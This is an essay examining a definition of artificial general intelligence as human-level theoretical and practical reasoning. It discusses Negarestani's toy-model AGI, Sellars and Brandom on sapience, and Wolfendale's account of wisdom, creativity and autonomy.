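# Defining artificial general intelligence by human-level theoretical and practical reasoning

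## What the definition says and the terms it uses

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose competence is broad and, on most definitions, at least at human level. Many researchers and companies say AGI is their goal, but they disagree about what would count as reaching it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement to conflicting values, since calling a performance intelligent is partly a description and partly an expression of approval. Some definitions are based on the paid work a system can do, others on its results on a set of tests.

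The philosopher Reza Negarestani is the main proponent of defining an AGI as an artificial sapient system whose theoretical and practical cognition is at least equal to a human's. "Sapient" means, roughly, able to understand concepts and to give and assess reasons. Theoretical cognition is reasoning about what is true, and practical cognition is reasoning about what to do. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani describes AGI as a hypothetical agent with "at the very least all the capacities of the human agent", and argues that it would also need the power to revise those capacities.

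The definition has four parts: an artificial system, sapience, human level as a minimum, and both theoretical and practical cognition. "Artificial system" is the least demanding of these. Negarestani allows the system to be a single agent or several, so a team of programs could qualify even if none of them would alone. "Artificial" also does not specify what the system is made of or how it works.

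The phrase "at least equal to a human's" allows for systems that surpass people. The wording covers all the capacities of a human agent, so if *s* is the system's level on some capacity and *h* is the human level, *s* ≥ *h* must hold for every capacity. A system that surpasses people in most respects but falls short in one does not qualify.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* spells out an assumption that often underlies talk of machines overtaking people, that all intelligences fall into one linear order with humans as a benchmark along it. Put this way, the floor avoids a common objection to such talk because it requires only that each capacity come in degrees. Two systems with different strengths could both meet it without either being more intelligent than the other.

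It is harder to decide whose level *h* is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, and points out that strength in one cognitive ability can weaken another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and partly for that reason plan badly. If she is right about the trade-off, no human would meet a standard that took the best human level on each capacity separately. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose a human baseline, meaning which people to compare the system with and under what conditions they take the test.

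### Sapience and sentience

A sentient creature can feel, or at least responds to its surroundings through sensation. A sapient one understands what it thinks or says and can give reasons for it. The definition concerns sapience, so an AGI in this sense need not feel anything.

The account of sapience behind the definition goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and to Robert Brandom, who developed his ideas. Its standard example is a parrot. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has used this example several times to introduce his view of mind and language. Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" exactly when a competent human observer would. The parrot and the observer then share what Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, which is a dependable tendency to respond in one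 way to one kind of stimulus and in another way to others. Such dispositions are common. Iron, for example, rusts in some environments and not in others, and to that extent it sorts environments into two kinds. Thermostats and land mines do something similar.

A child who sees the same ball as the parrot also says "That's red." She agrees that the ball is coloured, and objects if told that it is green all over. If she is told that the ball in the next room is scarlet, and she knows the word, she concludes that it is red too. The parrot does none of this. As Brandom points out, calling a thing red does not, for the parrot, imply that the thing is coloured or rule out that it is green. Grasping the concept red means being able to follow such connections, and the parrot can't, so it is only making noise. A listener may still be able to draw conclusions from that noise, as from the reading on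 a gauge.

Brandom (2018) generalises the point into a theory of meaning, in which a sentence gets its content, in the sense that matters for sapience, from the part it plays in reasoning. A claim can be a reason for other claims, and people can ask for reasons for it. Following Sellars, Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

When a speaker in this game reports what she sees, she responds to a stimulus, as the parrot does, but she also commits herself to a claim that she may have to defend, which the parrot does not. She can also respond without making the commitment, as a story of Sellars's that Brandom retells shows. John works in a tie shop and is good at telling colours. When the shop installs electric lights, he finds that ties that look green to him indoors are blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green." He is still disposed to call the tie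 green, but he now withholds his endorsement because he has reason to think the disposition misleading under these lights.

Sellars set a stricter condition in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". He rejected the proposal, which a critic had called the thermometer view, that "This is green" expresses knowledge whenever it comes from a reliable tendency to say so in the presence of green things. Reliability does give the report a kind of authority, since other people can infer from it that something green is there. But the speaker must also recognise that authority, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions, so she needs some idea of what those conditions are. It follows that nobody can know even one observed fact without knowing many other things.

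This looks circular. To know by observation that the ball is green, the child must already know that her reports are reliable, and she could have learned that only from earlier observations. Sellars answered that she must now remember what was true on those earlier occasions, but need not have known it at the time. Her first colour words may have been little better than the parrot's, and they became evidence once she had the concepts to use them that way.

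A four-year-old who knows that red things are coloured arguably satisfies Brandom's condition. It is less clear that she satisfies Sellars's, since she may never have considered whether her own reports are reliable. The difference matters for AGI because Sellars's condition already requires some self-knowledge.

In the same passage, Sellars wrote that to characterise a state as knowing is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. This is the essay's most often quoted phrase, and McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, credits him with introducing the image. Sellars contrasted this with giving an empirical description. An engineer who inspected a machine's circuits could establish that it is disposed to produce the word "red", but to find out whether it makes claims, she would have to see what else it can do with the word.

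That suggests testing a system for sapience by asking what follows from its answer, what would count against the answer, and how the system would defend it. The test gives evidence of how sapient a system is, but no obvious threshold. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and then a third word, and the example does not show how many connections a speaker must master before its noises count as speech. The parrot counts as less sapient than the child because it would need separate training for each new connection, whereas the child can work out connections that nobody taught her.

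Brandom also holds that observation and inference each need the other. The parrot fails because it makes no inferences, but a system that fluently inferred one sentence from another would also fail if none of its words were tied to perceptible things.

### Theoretical and practical reason

The division of reasoning into theoretical and practical is old, and the definition draws on Immanuel Kant's version. In *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant called knowledge theoretical when reason only determines what an object is, and practical when reason also makes the object actual. Elsewhere in the book, he described theoretical knowledge as knowledge of what is and practical knowledge as knowledge of what ought to be. The distinction matches the first two of the three questions that, as Garrath Williams recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason*, Kant thought covered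 all of reason's interests: what can I know, what must I do, and what may I hope?

Philosophers today distinguish theoretical from practical reason in more than one way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, Jay Wallace and Benedikt Kiesewetter first describe the distinction as one between facts and norms. On that reading, people use theoretical reason to explain and predict, from a standpoint open to anyone, and practical reason to work out what they ought to do, starting from their own situation. Wallace and Kiesewetter then give an alternative they consider arguably better, on which theoretical reason also concerns what one ought to do, in a sense, because it involves weighing the evidence for and against believing something. The two kinds of reasoning are then parallel and differ in whether they govern belief or action.

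The parallel reading fits the AGI definition well because it connects theoretical and practical cognition to sapience. Brandom, writing on Kant, says that applying a concept in a judgment or an action makes a person responsible for drawing the consequences of her commitments, finding reasons for them, and giving up those that conflict. On this view, theoretical and practical cognition are two uses of one ability to handle reasons, and a system without sapience would have neither, however accurate its outputs.

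Belief and intention still differ in what a person should do when one of them doesn't match the world. If she believes that she went shopping on Wednesday and finds that she did not, she should drop the belief. But if she intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that she has not yet gone, she has no reason to drop the intention and should go to the shop.

Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On the narrowest view that Wallace and Kiesewetter describe, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the intention is a further step outside reasoning. Broader views have it end in the intention or in the action itself. If practical reasoning ends in a belief, a written examination on what to do in various situations could in principle test all of a machine's practical reasoning. If it ends in intention or action, the tester has to put the machine in a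 situation where it can act and see whether it does what it has judged best. People often fail to do this. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should be at work on a conference paper. The standard of human-level practical cognition therefore allows for failures, as does the standard of human-level theoretical cognition.

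### Means and ends

Practical reasoning includes instrumental reasoning, which finds means to goals already fixed. It may also include reasoning about which goals to have. A medical case illustrates both, along with theoretical reasoning.

A doctor sees an 88-year-old woman with advanced heart failure who now has a fever, a cough and rapid breathing. The doctor listens to her chest, looks at an X-ray and concludes that she has bacterial pneumonia. This is theoretical reasoning, because the doctor asks what the illness is, uses evidence as reasons and arrives at a belief.

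The doctor then has to decide which drug to prescribe, which takes both kinds of reasoning. She uses theoretical reasoning to judge whether a certain antibiotic works against the likely bacteria and is safe given the patient's other illnesses, since these are matters of fact. The decision to prescribe it is practical, and also instrumental, because it takes for granted the aim of curing the infection.

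But the doctor may also have to ask whether prolonging life is the right aim for this patient, who may prefer a shorter time in comfort at home to a longer time in hospital. Facts are relevant to this question too, such as how long she is likely to live with and without treatment, what the treatment would be like, and what she has said she wants. Yet the doctor could know all of these facts and still have to decide what to aim at.

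Philosophers have long disputed whether reasoning can settle that last question. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and Ethics* (1998), many accounts hold that practical reasoning is solely instrumental and cannot determine which ends we should pursue. David Hume, whom Williams quotes, thought reason was "wholly inactive" and therefore could not be a source of conscience or morals. Kant disagreed. He granted that reason often only serves ends that come from the senses, and he called its rules in such cases pragmatic, but he thought that reason itself supplies the end of moral laws.

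Instrumentalism is the view that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the philosopher Candace Vogler regards it as the default view in contemporary philosophy and infers that some compelling insight must lie behind it, despite the many refutations critics have offered. An instrumentalist would say that the doctor who seems to be choosing between two ends, longer life and greater comfort, is choosing between possible means to a further aim, perhaps giving the patient what the patient wants.

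The reply is that this only moves the question to the patient, who may not have a settled want for the doctor to serve. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation defending non-instrumental reasoning, argues that a person can learn what the things she desires are like, discover that they are incompatible, and so have a rational need to revise her desires. This fits the patient, who wants to live as long as possible and also to stay clear-headed at home. Once she understands what the hospital treatment involves, she sees that she cannot have both, and she has to work out which matters more without a fixed goal to guide her. An instrumentalist could answer that she simply finds out which desire is stronger. That seems a poor description, since people in her position look for reasons and can later think they chose badly, but it is hard to show that it is false.

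Whether a system meets the definition of AGI may depend on whether instrumentalism is true. A system might diagnose and choose drugs better than any doctor, but always in the service of an aim that the hospital has set. If instrumentalism is true, this system may have practical cognition in full, but if it is false, the system lacks a part of practical cognition that ordinary people have, and more skill at diagnosis or prescription would not supply it. Negarestani takes the more demanding view and counts the appraisal of values among the abilities that define the human. From here on, "practical cognition" has that wider sense, and "instrumental reasoning" refers to the narrower part.

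### The history of the term

The ambition to build a machine with human-like intelligence is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Pei Wang recounts that most of the field turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, after several ambitious projects had failed. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in 2026), Wang writes that for many researchers AGI is the original "AI", with a "G" added to distinguish it from the narrower work.

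Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote his description of systems that match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. This description already sets human level as a minimum. It also roughly covers theory and practice, since the systems must be able to reason and be usable for work.

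In 2001 Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and the term did not spread from it. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which Burnell and colleagues date to 2007 and Wang to 2006. The book's definition required AI systems to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", to be able to solve various kinds of complex problems in various contexts, and to be able to learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created.

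Unlike Gubrud's definition, Goertzel and Pennachin's does not compare the system with humans, so a system well below human level could in principle satisfy it. It also includes a requirement about the system's relation to itself, which Gubrud's lacks.

The name caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term was a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" used to separate researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else. She adds that work on supposedly narrow goals such as game-playing later helped the field as a whole.

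The word "general" has no single meaning either. Wang writes that for some people, a general system can solve every problem humans can solve. He and Goertzel proposed in 2007 that a general system should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A system that cannot practise medicine today would fail the first definition but might meet the second if it could learn medicine.

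### Three questions for every case

Definitions of AGI differ in whether the system must match people's performance at particular tasks, their underlying abilities, their capacity to learn, or their reasoning about ends as well as means. A definition in terms of cognition leaves out most physical skills, which other definitions include. One well-known test, for example, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard leaving out the body as a judgment about which tasks are valuable.

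The parrot gives the right answer every time without having the ability in question. To test for a match, a tester therefore needs some reason to think that a good result comes from that ability. The tester also needs a defensible choice of people for comparison.

Definitions also differ on whether the system must be able to change or understand itself. Goertzel and Pennachin required self-understanding, and Sellars held that ordinary observation already involves a little of it. Negarestani requires that the system be able to revise itself. Many other definitions require neither, so a system could meet them even if its goals could never change and it had no accurate view of its own limits.

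## Negarestani: the capacities of a human agent, and the power to revise them

Reza Negarestani is an Iranian philosopher who used to work as a systems engineer. He wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under the influence of Nick Land, who expects capitalism to produce an artificial intelligence that humans cannot understand. Negarestani has since rejected this view. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Vincent Le (2019), who sides with Land, reads Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) as an argument with Land, although Negarestani never mentions him there.

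The book shares its central argument with the shorter essay "An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI". Negarestani asks whether an AGI should mirror humans or diverge from them if it must have at least all the capacities of a human agent, and his answer depends on what a human is.

### Mirroring humans or diverging from them

Negarestani thinks that people on both sides of the debate about AGI see a human as a creature with a certain kind of brain and a certain way of experiencing the world. If they are right, an AGI has no reason to mirror humans. Sceptics conclude from this view that machines cannot have general intelligence, because they tie it to human biology or the human form of experience, which machines lack.

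Many enthusiasts make the opposite mistake, which Negarestani calls "hard parochialism". Because prediction, pattern recognition and problem solving occur throughout nature, they treat general intelligence as more of these behaviours, which an engineer could build just by reproducing enough of them and joining them together. Negarestani objects that this makes the notion of general intelligence too thin to distinguish anything.

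At the launch of the book in November 2018, Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, discussed a three-level hierarchy. Intelligent behaviours such as problem solving are at the bottom. Above them is mind, which makes the world intelligible, and at the top is intelligence, which works out what to think and do with the capacities of mind. On this view, adding more intelligent behaviours never produces a mind, because a mind depends on how they fit together. For example, a program can find the exit of a maze every time without having any standard for judging whether it should go there.

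Negarestani considers these enthusiasts parochial, even though many of them pride themselves on not putting humans at the centre. He argues that people who ignore what is distinctive about human reasoning still bring human assumptions with them, and are less likely to notice. In an example Le reports from the book, stories about superintelligence often describe a very powerful predictor but also credit it with goals, plans for self-improvement and a talent for plotting. The system would need to know something about itself to have any of these, and the storytellers don't explain how it could.

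Negarestani offers another definition of the human, based on the abilities that certain activities require. One such activity is sustained and organised self-transformation, in which an agent determines what it will be and revises what it is. Others are appraising values, and deciding and acting on objective knowledge that can be deepened. The last is deliberate interaction with others, which includes threats and plotting as well as negotiation and persuasion, so the abilities are not all virtues. Objective knowledge belongs to theoretical cognition, and the appraisal of values belongs to practical cognition.

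If this is what being human means, an AGI should mirror humans. Negarestani calls this functional mirroring, because the system must do what human capacities do, but can have any structure that allows this. The idea goes back to his earlier e-flux essay, *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, in which he treated sentience as a biological category and sapience as a rational one.

### From abilities to what they require

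An engineer cannot work out what to build from a list of abilities alone, so Negarestani turns to Kant, who asked what has to be in place before anyone can have objective knowledge. Negarestani separates what arises when a mind exercises its powers ("realizabilities") from the conditions and capacities that make those powers possible ("realizers"). He starts with an ability that people plainly have, such as recognising an object, and works out which simpler tasks it depends on. Those tasks can be described without mentioning neurons, so the description leaves open whether a machine could perform them.

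Kant's three "syntheses" are an analysis of this kind. Someone looking at a Lego robot receives many impressions at once, of red, of grey, of edges. The synthesis of apprehension gives each a place in space and time, so that she can tell them apart. As she walks round the robot, the synthesis of reproduction carries earlier views over into later ones, so that she still has the front in mind when she sees the back. The synthesis of recognition brings all the views under one concept, and she takes them to be views of a single robot.

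Negarestani also uses building the robot as an analogy for the whole process. The blocks stand for the images, and the picture that guides the builder stands for the concept. Just as the picture determines which blocks to use and how they go together, a concept is a rule for combining what the senses supply.

The analogy does not explain where the picture comes from. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani argues that a mind gets its concepts from other speakers. He imagines an automaton, named Kanzi after a bonobo with a talent for artificial languages, and adds capacities to it one at a time. Thomas Moynihan's sympathetic review, *The Child is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), describes the result as the story of an education from infancy to adulthood.

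Kanzi starts with sensors, a memory and a few preferences, such as staying intact. In a scene borrowed from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it registers a fuzzy grey patch (a monkey) that comes out from behind another patch (a bush) and approaches a black one. According to Le's summary, it can track where these things happen and in what order, but has no concept of a monkey or of itself. Negarestani then gives it a voice and two companions who can already speak. Kanzi learns to match their sounds to what it registers. Sometimes their reports conflict with its own impressions, and it has to learn the difference between how things seem and how they are. Later it learns to combine sounds into symbols and to follow which claims support or exclude others.

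Negarestani concludes that any mind, biological or not, needs a community and a public language. According to Moynihan, Negarestani also concludes that human-level intelligence will probably arise only among several interacting agents.

Negarestani calls the construction a "toy model", meaning one simple enough for people to see its assumptions and change them. He wants it to accommodate ideas from physics, neuroscience, linguistics, developmental psychology and computer science. He thinks AI researchers went wrong when they took a method that worked in a narrow domain and made it a theory of the whole mind, as they did with symbol manipulation and later with statistical learning.

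### The conditions that shape experience

Negarestani calls functional mirroring, the reproduction of human abilities, a "soft parochialist" approach. He considers it necessary for artificial general intelligence, but his answer to whether it is sufficient is "an emphatic No". People describe their own abilities from within a particular kind of experience, and they may build accidental features of that experience into the machine.

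Negarestani calls the conditions that shape experience "transcendental structures", a term he adapts from Kant. Some are bodily, such as the nervous system and the way the body moves. Others are linguistic, such as the vocabulary and logical structure of natural languages. He also includes the frameworks in which scientists build theories, and historical, economic and political institutions. These structures make experience possible and also restrict it. Human eyes, for example, allow people to see, but they also determine which wavelengths of light people think of as colours.

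In the conversation with Mackay, Negarestani asks why an AGI would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans, since that taste depends on how humans happen to experience things. This does little to undermine the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, because a machine can show that it can make coffee without wanting any. But it does illustrate how easily a standard for intelligence can include a local human preference.

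As a remedy, Negarestani proposes a critique of these structures. Researchers would first separate what any agent needs from what only humans have. They would then explore how the structures might vary and what abilities would result, and finally build mechanisms to support the new abilities, in people as well as machines. He sees this critique as overlapping with the construction of AGI, and does not ask AGI researchers to wait for its outcome.

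### Boltzmann and the direction of time

Negarestani's main example of an accident mistaken for a necessity is the experience of time. People experience time as running from past to future, and scientific explanations often follow the same direction, explaining a later state by an earlier one. Negarestani uses the work of the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann to argue that observers may be reading this direction into the world.

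Boltzmann wanted to explain why entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases over time. The laws governing single molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so it is strange that large numbers of molecules change in only one direction. He divided the possible positions and momenta of molecules into small cells and counted the ways of distributing molecules among them.

If a box holds 100 gas molecules, for example, there is only one way for all of them to be in the left half, but there are about 10²⁹ ways for them to split evenly between the two halves. Entropy is proportional to log *W*, where *W* is the number of arrangements that look the same from outside, so the even split has much higher entropy. A gas that starts on the left will almost certainly spread out.

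But the counting applies equally to the past and the future. Suppose the gas is partly spread out now. Most of its possible arrangements lead to a more even spread later. Because the molecular laws are reversible, most of them also come from a more even spread earlier. The argument therefore implies that entropy was higher yesterday as well as tomorrow, which contradicts all memories and records. Boltzmann came to see that the real puzzle was why entropy had been so low in the past.

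Boltzmann's original proof got its direction in time from the assumption that the velocities of two molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. He did not assume this of molecules that had just collided. The molecular laws do not justify this difference, which seems natural only to someone who already expects causes to come before effects. Boltzmann later suggested that the universe as a whole has no direction of time, just as space has no up or down. Living beings in a given region would call the direction of less probable states the past, as people on Earth call the direction of its centre "down".

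Negarestani concludes that nobody can infer the nature of time from how people experience it. He also suggests, more boldly, that if ideas such as cause and initial condition carry a bias from experience, the sciences that rely on them, including cognitive science and AI, may need major revision. The definition of AGI depends only on the first claim. An AGI must be able to track the order in which things affect it, but it need not do so the way humans do.

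The example shows that a habit of experience can get into physics and that a physicist can find it. It is less clear that an AGI could do without this habit. Boltzmann suggested that the direction of time depends on where a being lives, not on whether it is human. A computer that stores records is in the same region of the universe as its users, so it would presumably distinguish past from future as they do.

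### Where self-transformation comes in

Human capacities already include self-transformation in the ordinary sense: people revise their beliefs, their concepts and sometimes their values, as when someone gives up a prejudice after an argument. A system that could do none of this would fall below human level even if it matched people at everything else.

The critique of transcendental structure requires much more of the agent, which must revise the conditions of its own experience and even the list of capacities that defines it. Negarestani takes the idea from Hegel. As he explained to Mackay, an agent's conception of itself gives it grounds for changing itself, and the change leads to a new conception. For instance, people who come to see themselves as citizens rather than subjects start to make demands of their rulers, and in doing so learn what citizens can be. Negarestani holds that this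 ability to revise oneself is what is significant about the human, and that AGI would be "simply the continuation and realization of this meaning".

In a passage that Moynihan quotes from the book, Negarestani writes that an agent with the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers had built it to maximise paperclip production. Moynihan concludes that fears of such a machine are probably overwrought. This conclusion is too quick, because people often keep goals they could revise, and an agent that revises its goals may adopt worse ones.

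Le, following Land, objects that goals matter less than Negarestani supposes, because an agent needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, and so every agent's real goal is to become more intelligent. But intelligence can be a means to every goal without being the real goal. Almost any plan a person might have requires money, and it does not follow that everyone's real goal is to be rich.

### A definition of AGI or an ideal for people

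If the stronger kind of self-transformation is included, it is doubtful that Negarestani has defined a kind of machine at all. In the essay he writes that the human and AGI become "non-tautological synonyms". He told Mackay that AGI is not "something out there" but sums up how people think about themselves, and Mackay said that the book is not straightforwardly about AI. The book's publisher, Urbanomic, says it treats the history of philosophy as the development of a programme for AGI. If AGI is the goal of humanity's effort to remake itself, no tester could show that a machine had reached it, and no living person has reached it either.

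Negarestani's best reply would be to separate the standard a system has to meet from the method researchers use to find it. He introduces functional mirroring as a requirement on understanding general intelligence and on modelling and constructing AGI. The critique can likewise be read as work that researchers do to avoid mistaking accidental features of humans for requirements. The system itself would then need only the capacities that people now have, including the ordinary capacity for self-revision. This reading makes the essay much less ambitious, but it leaves a definition that someone could apply.

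In a later essay, Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he describes rationality as the practices that "force revision to meet resistance", such as counterargument and replication. A system that changes its answer whenever a user objects, or never changes it, does not revise itself in this sense. A tester could raise good and bad objections and see whether the system changes its answer only in response to the good ones. The tester would still have to judge how deep the revision must go, since giving up an answer is much easier than giving up a concept or a goal.

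### Which capacities are necessary

Negarestani also needs a way to distinguish what any mind requires from what humans happen to have. Humans are the only uncontested example of the kind of mind he describes, and on his own account their structures limit what they can find out about it. Any list of necessary capacities they draw up may therefore include some that humans merely happen to have. Le thinks Negarestani has made this mistake by treating giving and asking for reasons as the only form of intelligence, when it is one of many possible forms.

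Le's main counterexample, which comes from Land, is Bitcoin. The network uses calculation rather than debate to settle which transactions are genuine. This is weak evidence for another form of general intelligence, because the network establishes only what is in its own ledger, and the people who run the software still argue about changes to its rules. Le's remarks on connectionism are a stronger objection. A connectionist system consists of many simple linked units and can produce complex behaviour without explicit rules. If such a system came to reason as well as people do without ever having learned a language from anyone, Negarestani's list of necessary conditions would be wrong.

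Negarestani admits that his method is circular, because he describes a mind without concepts by analogy with one that has them. He argues that the circle is virtuous because controlled analogies can lead step by step to a mind he no longer has to describe by analogy. Le quotes the book, in which Negarestani calls his attempt to separate the necessary from the contingent "incomplete at best and fundamentally crude at worst".

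This modesty suggests that Negarestani's best reply is to treat his list of capacities as a hypothesis. Boltzmann found an assumption that came from human experience without stepping outside that experience, by noticing that his counting argument could not supply the direction of time he had drawn from it. AGI researchers could similarly remove a supposed condition from their model and see what the system can still do. Negarestani says that people learn from a toy model by breaking it.

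The reply works only if he would accept a negative result. Faced with a successful reasoner that had no social history, he could say that it was not reasoning, because no move counts as correct or incorrect without a community to judge it. That would make the need for a community true by definition, and an engineer could learn nothing from it. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a mostly favourable review, lists exactly how normative judgments emerge as one of the book's open questions. Without an answer, it is hard to say whether they can come only from a community.

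### Statistical learning and language models

Language models come close to being a test case for Negarestani's argument against statistical learning, since they are connectionist systems trained in large part to predict text. He made the argument in 2018, before these models became prominent. A reader's review, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, points out that the book has little on the subject even for its date.

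Negarestani argued against the view that induction, which draws general conclusions from observed cases, is enough for general intelligence. Le sets out the argument, which draws on David Hume's point that past regularities do not guarantee future ones. Negarestani adds Bertrand Russell's puzzle that the universe might have begun a few minutes ago, complete with false memories, so a purely inductive reasoner cannot even be sure of its data. Preferring the simplest theory that fits does not help, because a false theory can be simpler than the true one. Negarestani concludes that general intelligence must combine several methods of inquiry. Moynihan quotes him insisting elsewhere in the book that "prediction isn't explanation".

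If this argument limited what machines can do, it would limit people too, since they have no agreed answer to Hume or Russell either, and they are Negarestani's model of general intelligence. Both puzzles concern whether inductive conclusions are justified, whereas an engineer wants to know whether statistical training can produce a system that reasons. Negarestani has particular reason to separate these questions because, as Moynihan explains, it is central to his philosophy that the causes of a belief do not settle whether it is justified. Similarly, the process that gave a system its abilities does not settle what those abilities are, so someone who defines mind by what it does has to look at what the system does.

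In the essay, Negarestani warned that development would stop when researchers treated a narrow success as a model of the whole mind, and that the summer of AI "turns out to be a winter all along". That forecast was wrong. Systems that learn statistically now write programs and prove theorems. Negarestani also told Mackay that saying "this is blue" implies that the thing is coloured and not red, and that no single specialised algorithm could do what such a web of concepts does. Language models follow these connections easily and can explain them when asked.

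In the same conversation, however, Negarestani said that researchers could capture conceptual behaviour statistically and computationally, provided that they used different levels of statistical description and different models of computation. He rejected induction as a complete theory of mind, but not the use of statistical methods to build one. The 2019 review in Triple Ampersand takes a similar view of predictive processing, a theory that explains perception as the reduction of errors in the brain's predictions. The reviewer finds the theory convincing about perception, but thinks that both it and the book leave gaps in their accounts of reasoning.

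Negarestani's best reply today would be to cite language models as evidence for his view. They learned largely from text in which people make claims, draw conclusions and object to one another. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, a French commentary on his 2025 essay, observes that these models extract statistical regularities from the products of human thought. Le needs a counterexample of a mind that developed without any contribution from a community, so language models do not qualify. But they do not prove that a community is necessary, since they show only that a system can learn a great deal from a community's records.

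The same fact exposes them to Negarestani's criticism of soft parochialism. A model that learns from human writing picks up human tenses, categories and habits of explanation along with the logic of concepts, and predicting the text doesn't require it to separate them. It could match people's capacities and still reproduce the accidents of their experience. It is also unclear how far such a model can revise itself. It can withdraw a claim when someone raises a good objection during a conversation. But a person who loses an argument may still think differently a week later, while the model starts its next conversation from the same point unless its developers have added some form of memory or further training.

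## Wolfendale: a mind that can question its own goals

Peter Wolfendale is an independent philosopher who, like Negarestani, draws on Kant, Hegel and Brandom. In *Geist in the machine* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon, he argues that freedom is what makes human beings unique and asks whether anyone could build it into a machine. (*Geist* is Hegel's word for mind or spirit.) He divides freedom into capacities that a machine could have separately, so a system could reason as well as a person without ever questioning whether its goals are worth pursuing.

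### Intelligence, consciousness and personhood

Wolfendale thinks that debates about human-like machines often go wrong because people confuse intelligence, consciousness and personhood. Most AI researchers now treat intelligence as the capacity to solve problems. He thinks this approach leaves the term "AGI" vague, since it could mean either solving a wide but finite range of problems or learning and improving without limit.

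Wolfendale divides consciousness into inward and outward forms. The inward forms include what an experience is like, such as the redness of a sunset, and sentience, which for him is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The outward forms include intentionality, the way a mental state is about something else, and sapience, the grasp of concepts.

John Searle denied that computers could be sapient. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows complex instructions and so appears to speak the language fluently. Searle concluded that a computer's symbols do not refer to things in the way that brain states do. Wolfendale replies that this special power of brain states is as suspicious as an experience nobody can describe. This objection is fair, but it does not show that computers are sapient.

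To be a person, something must first be an agent that acts for reasons. A thermostat "decides" to turn on the boiler only by analogy. A crow that makes a hook to scoop up grubs comes closer to real reasoning, and so does a chess program that sacrifices its queen to set up a checkmate. But people also reason about which goals to pursue.

Negarestani's definition of AGI combines sapience, which this scheme places under consciousness, with problem solving, which it places under intelligence. If practical cognition includes choosing ends, the definition also includes the distinctive feature of personhood.

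### Wisdom, creativity and autonomy

Wolfendale argues that human freedom consists of wisdom, creativity and autonomy. Wisdom is the ability to use one's own intelligence. A wise thinker breaks a complex problem into parts, applies a suitable skill to each, and treats understanding the problem as a separate problem. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, could beat the best human players, but it would never consider flipping the board or bribing a judge. Wolfendale adds that most problems are not well defined at the start. For example, someone who sets out to compose jazz may not know what success would sound like.

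The frame problem, an older difficulty in AI, shows why this matters. In the interview *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (2021), Wolfendale describes a program that deduces how to cook an omelette from a list of facts. Its programmer has to tell it that the eggs cook faster on a higher heat, and that nothing changes if it starts to rain outside. Almost anything could be relevant to anything else, so the list soon becomes unmanageable. A generally intelligent agent has to work out what is relevant to a problem and reconsider when its first view of it fails.

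Creativity is the capacity to invent rules. Following a rule is usually easier than finding one, as checking a proof is easier than discovering it. When there are too many options to try, a thinker needs heuristics, shortcuts that usually work well enough. Wolfendale argues that no amount of computing power will close the gap between generating solutions and evaluating them. But people face the same gap, so it is no reason to think that machines cannot be creative. He expects machines to invent more and more rules of their own.

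Wolfendale defines autonomy as the capacity to question one's motives, an idea he takes from Kant. But he denies that anyone could choose all her priorities at once, because without any influence from biology or society she would have no reason to choose anything. She also would not be choosing for herself if one priority, such as survival or pleasure, determined all the others, because nature or upbringing would have fixed that priority. An autonomous person has many projects, preferences and principles, and revises them when they conflict.

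*The Revenge of Reason* (2026), a series of short pieces about Wolfendale's book of that name, connects these capacities to the division between theory and practice. People can revise any of their concepts in theoretical reasoning and any of their priorities in practical reasoning. Autonomy is therefore practical. Creativity is theoretical when someone invents a concept or a hypothesis, but a doctor who devises a new treatment uses creativity in instrumental reasoning. Wisdom belongs to both, since a person can direct her intelligence at finding out what is true or getting something done.

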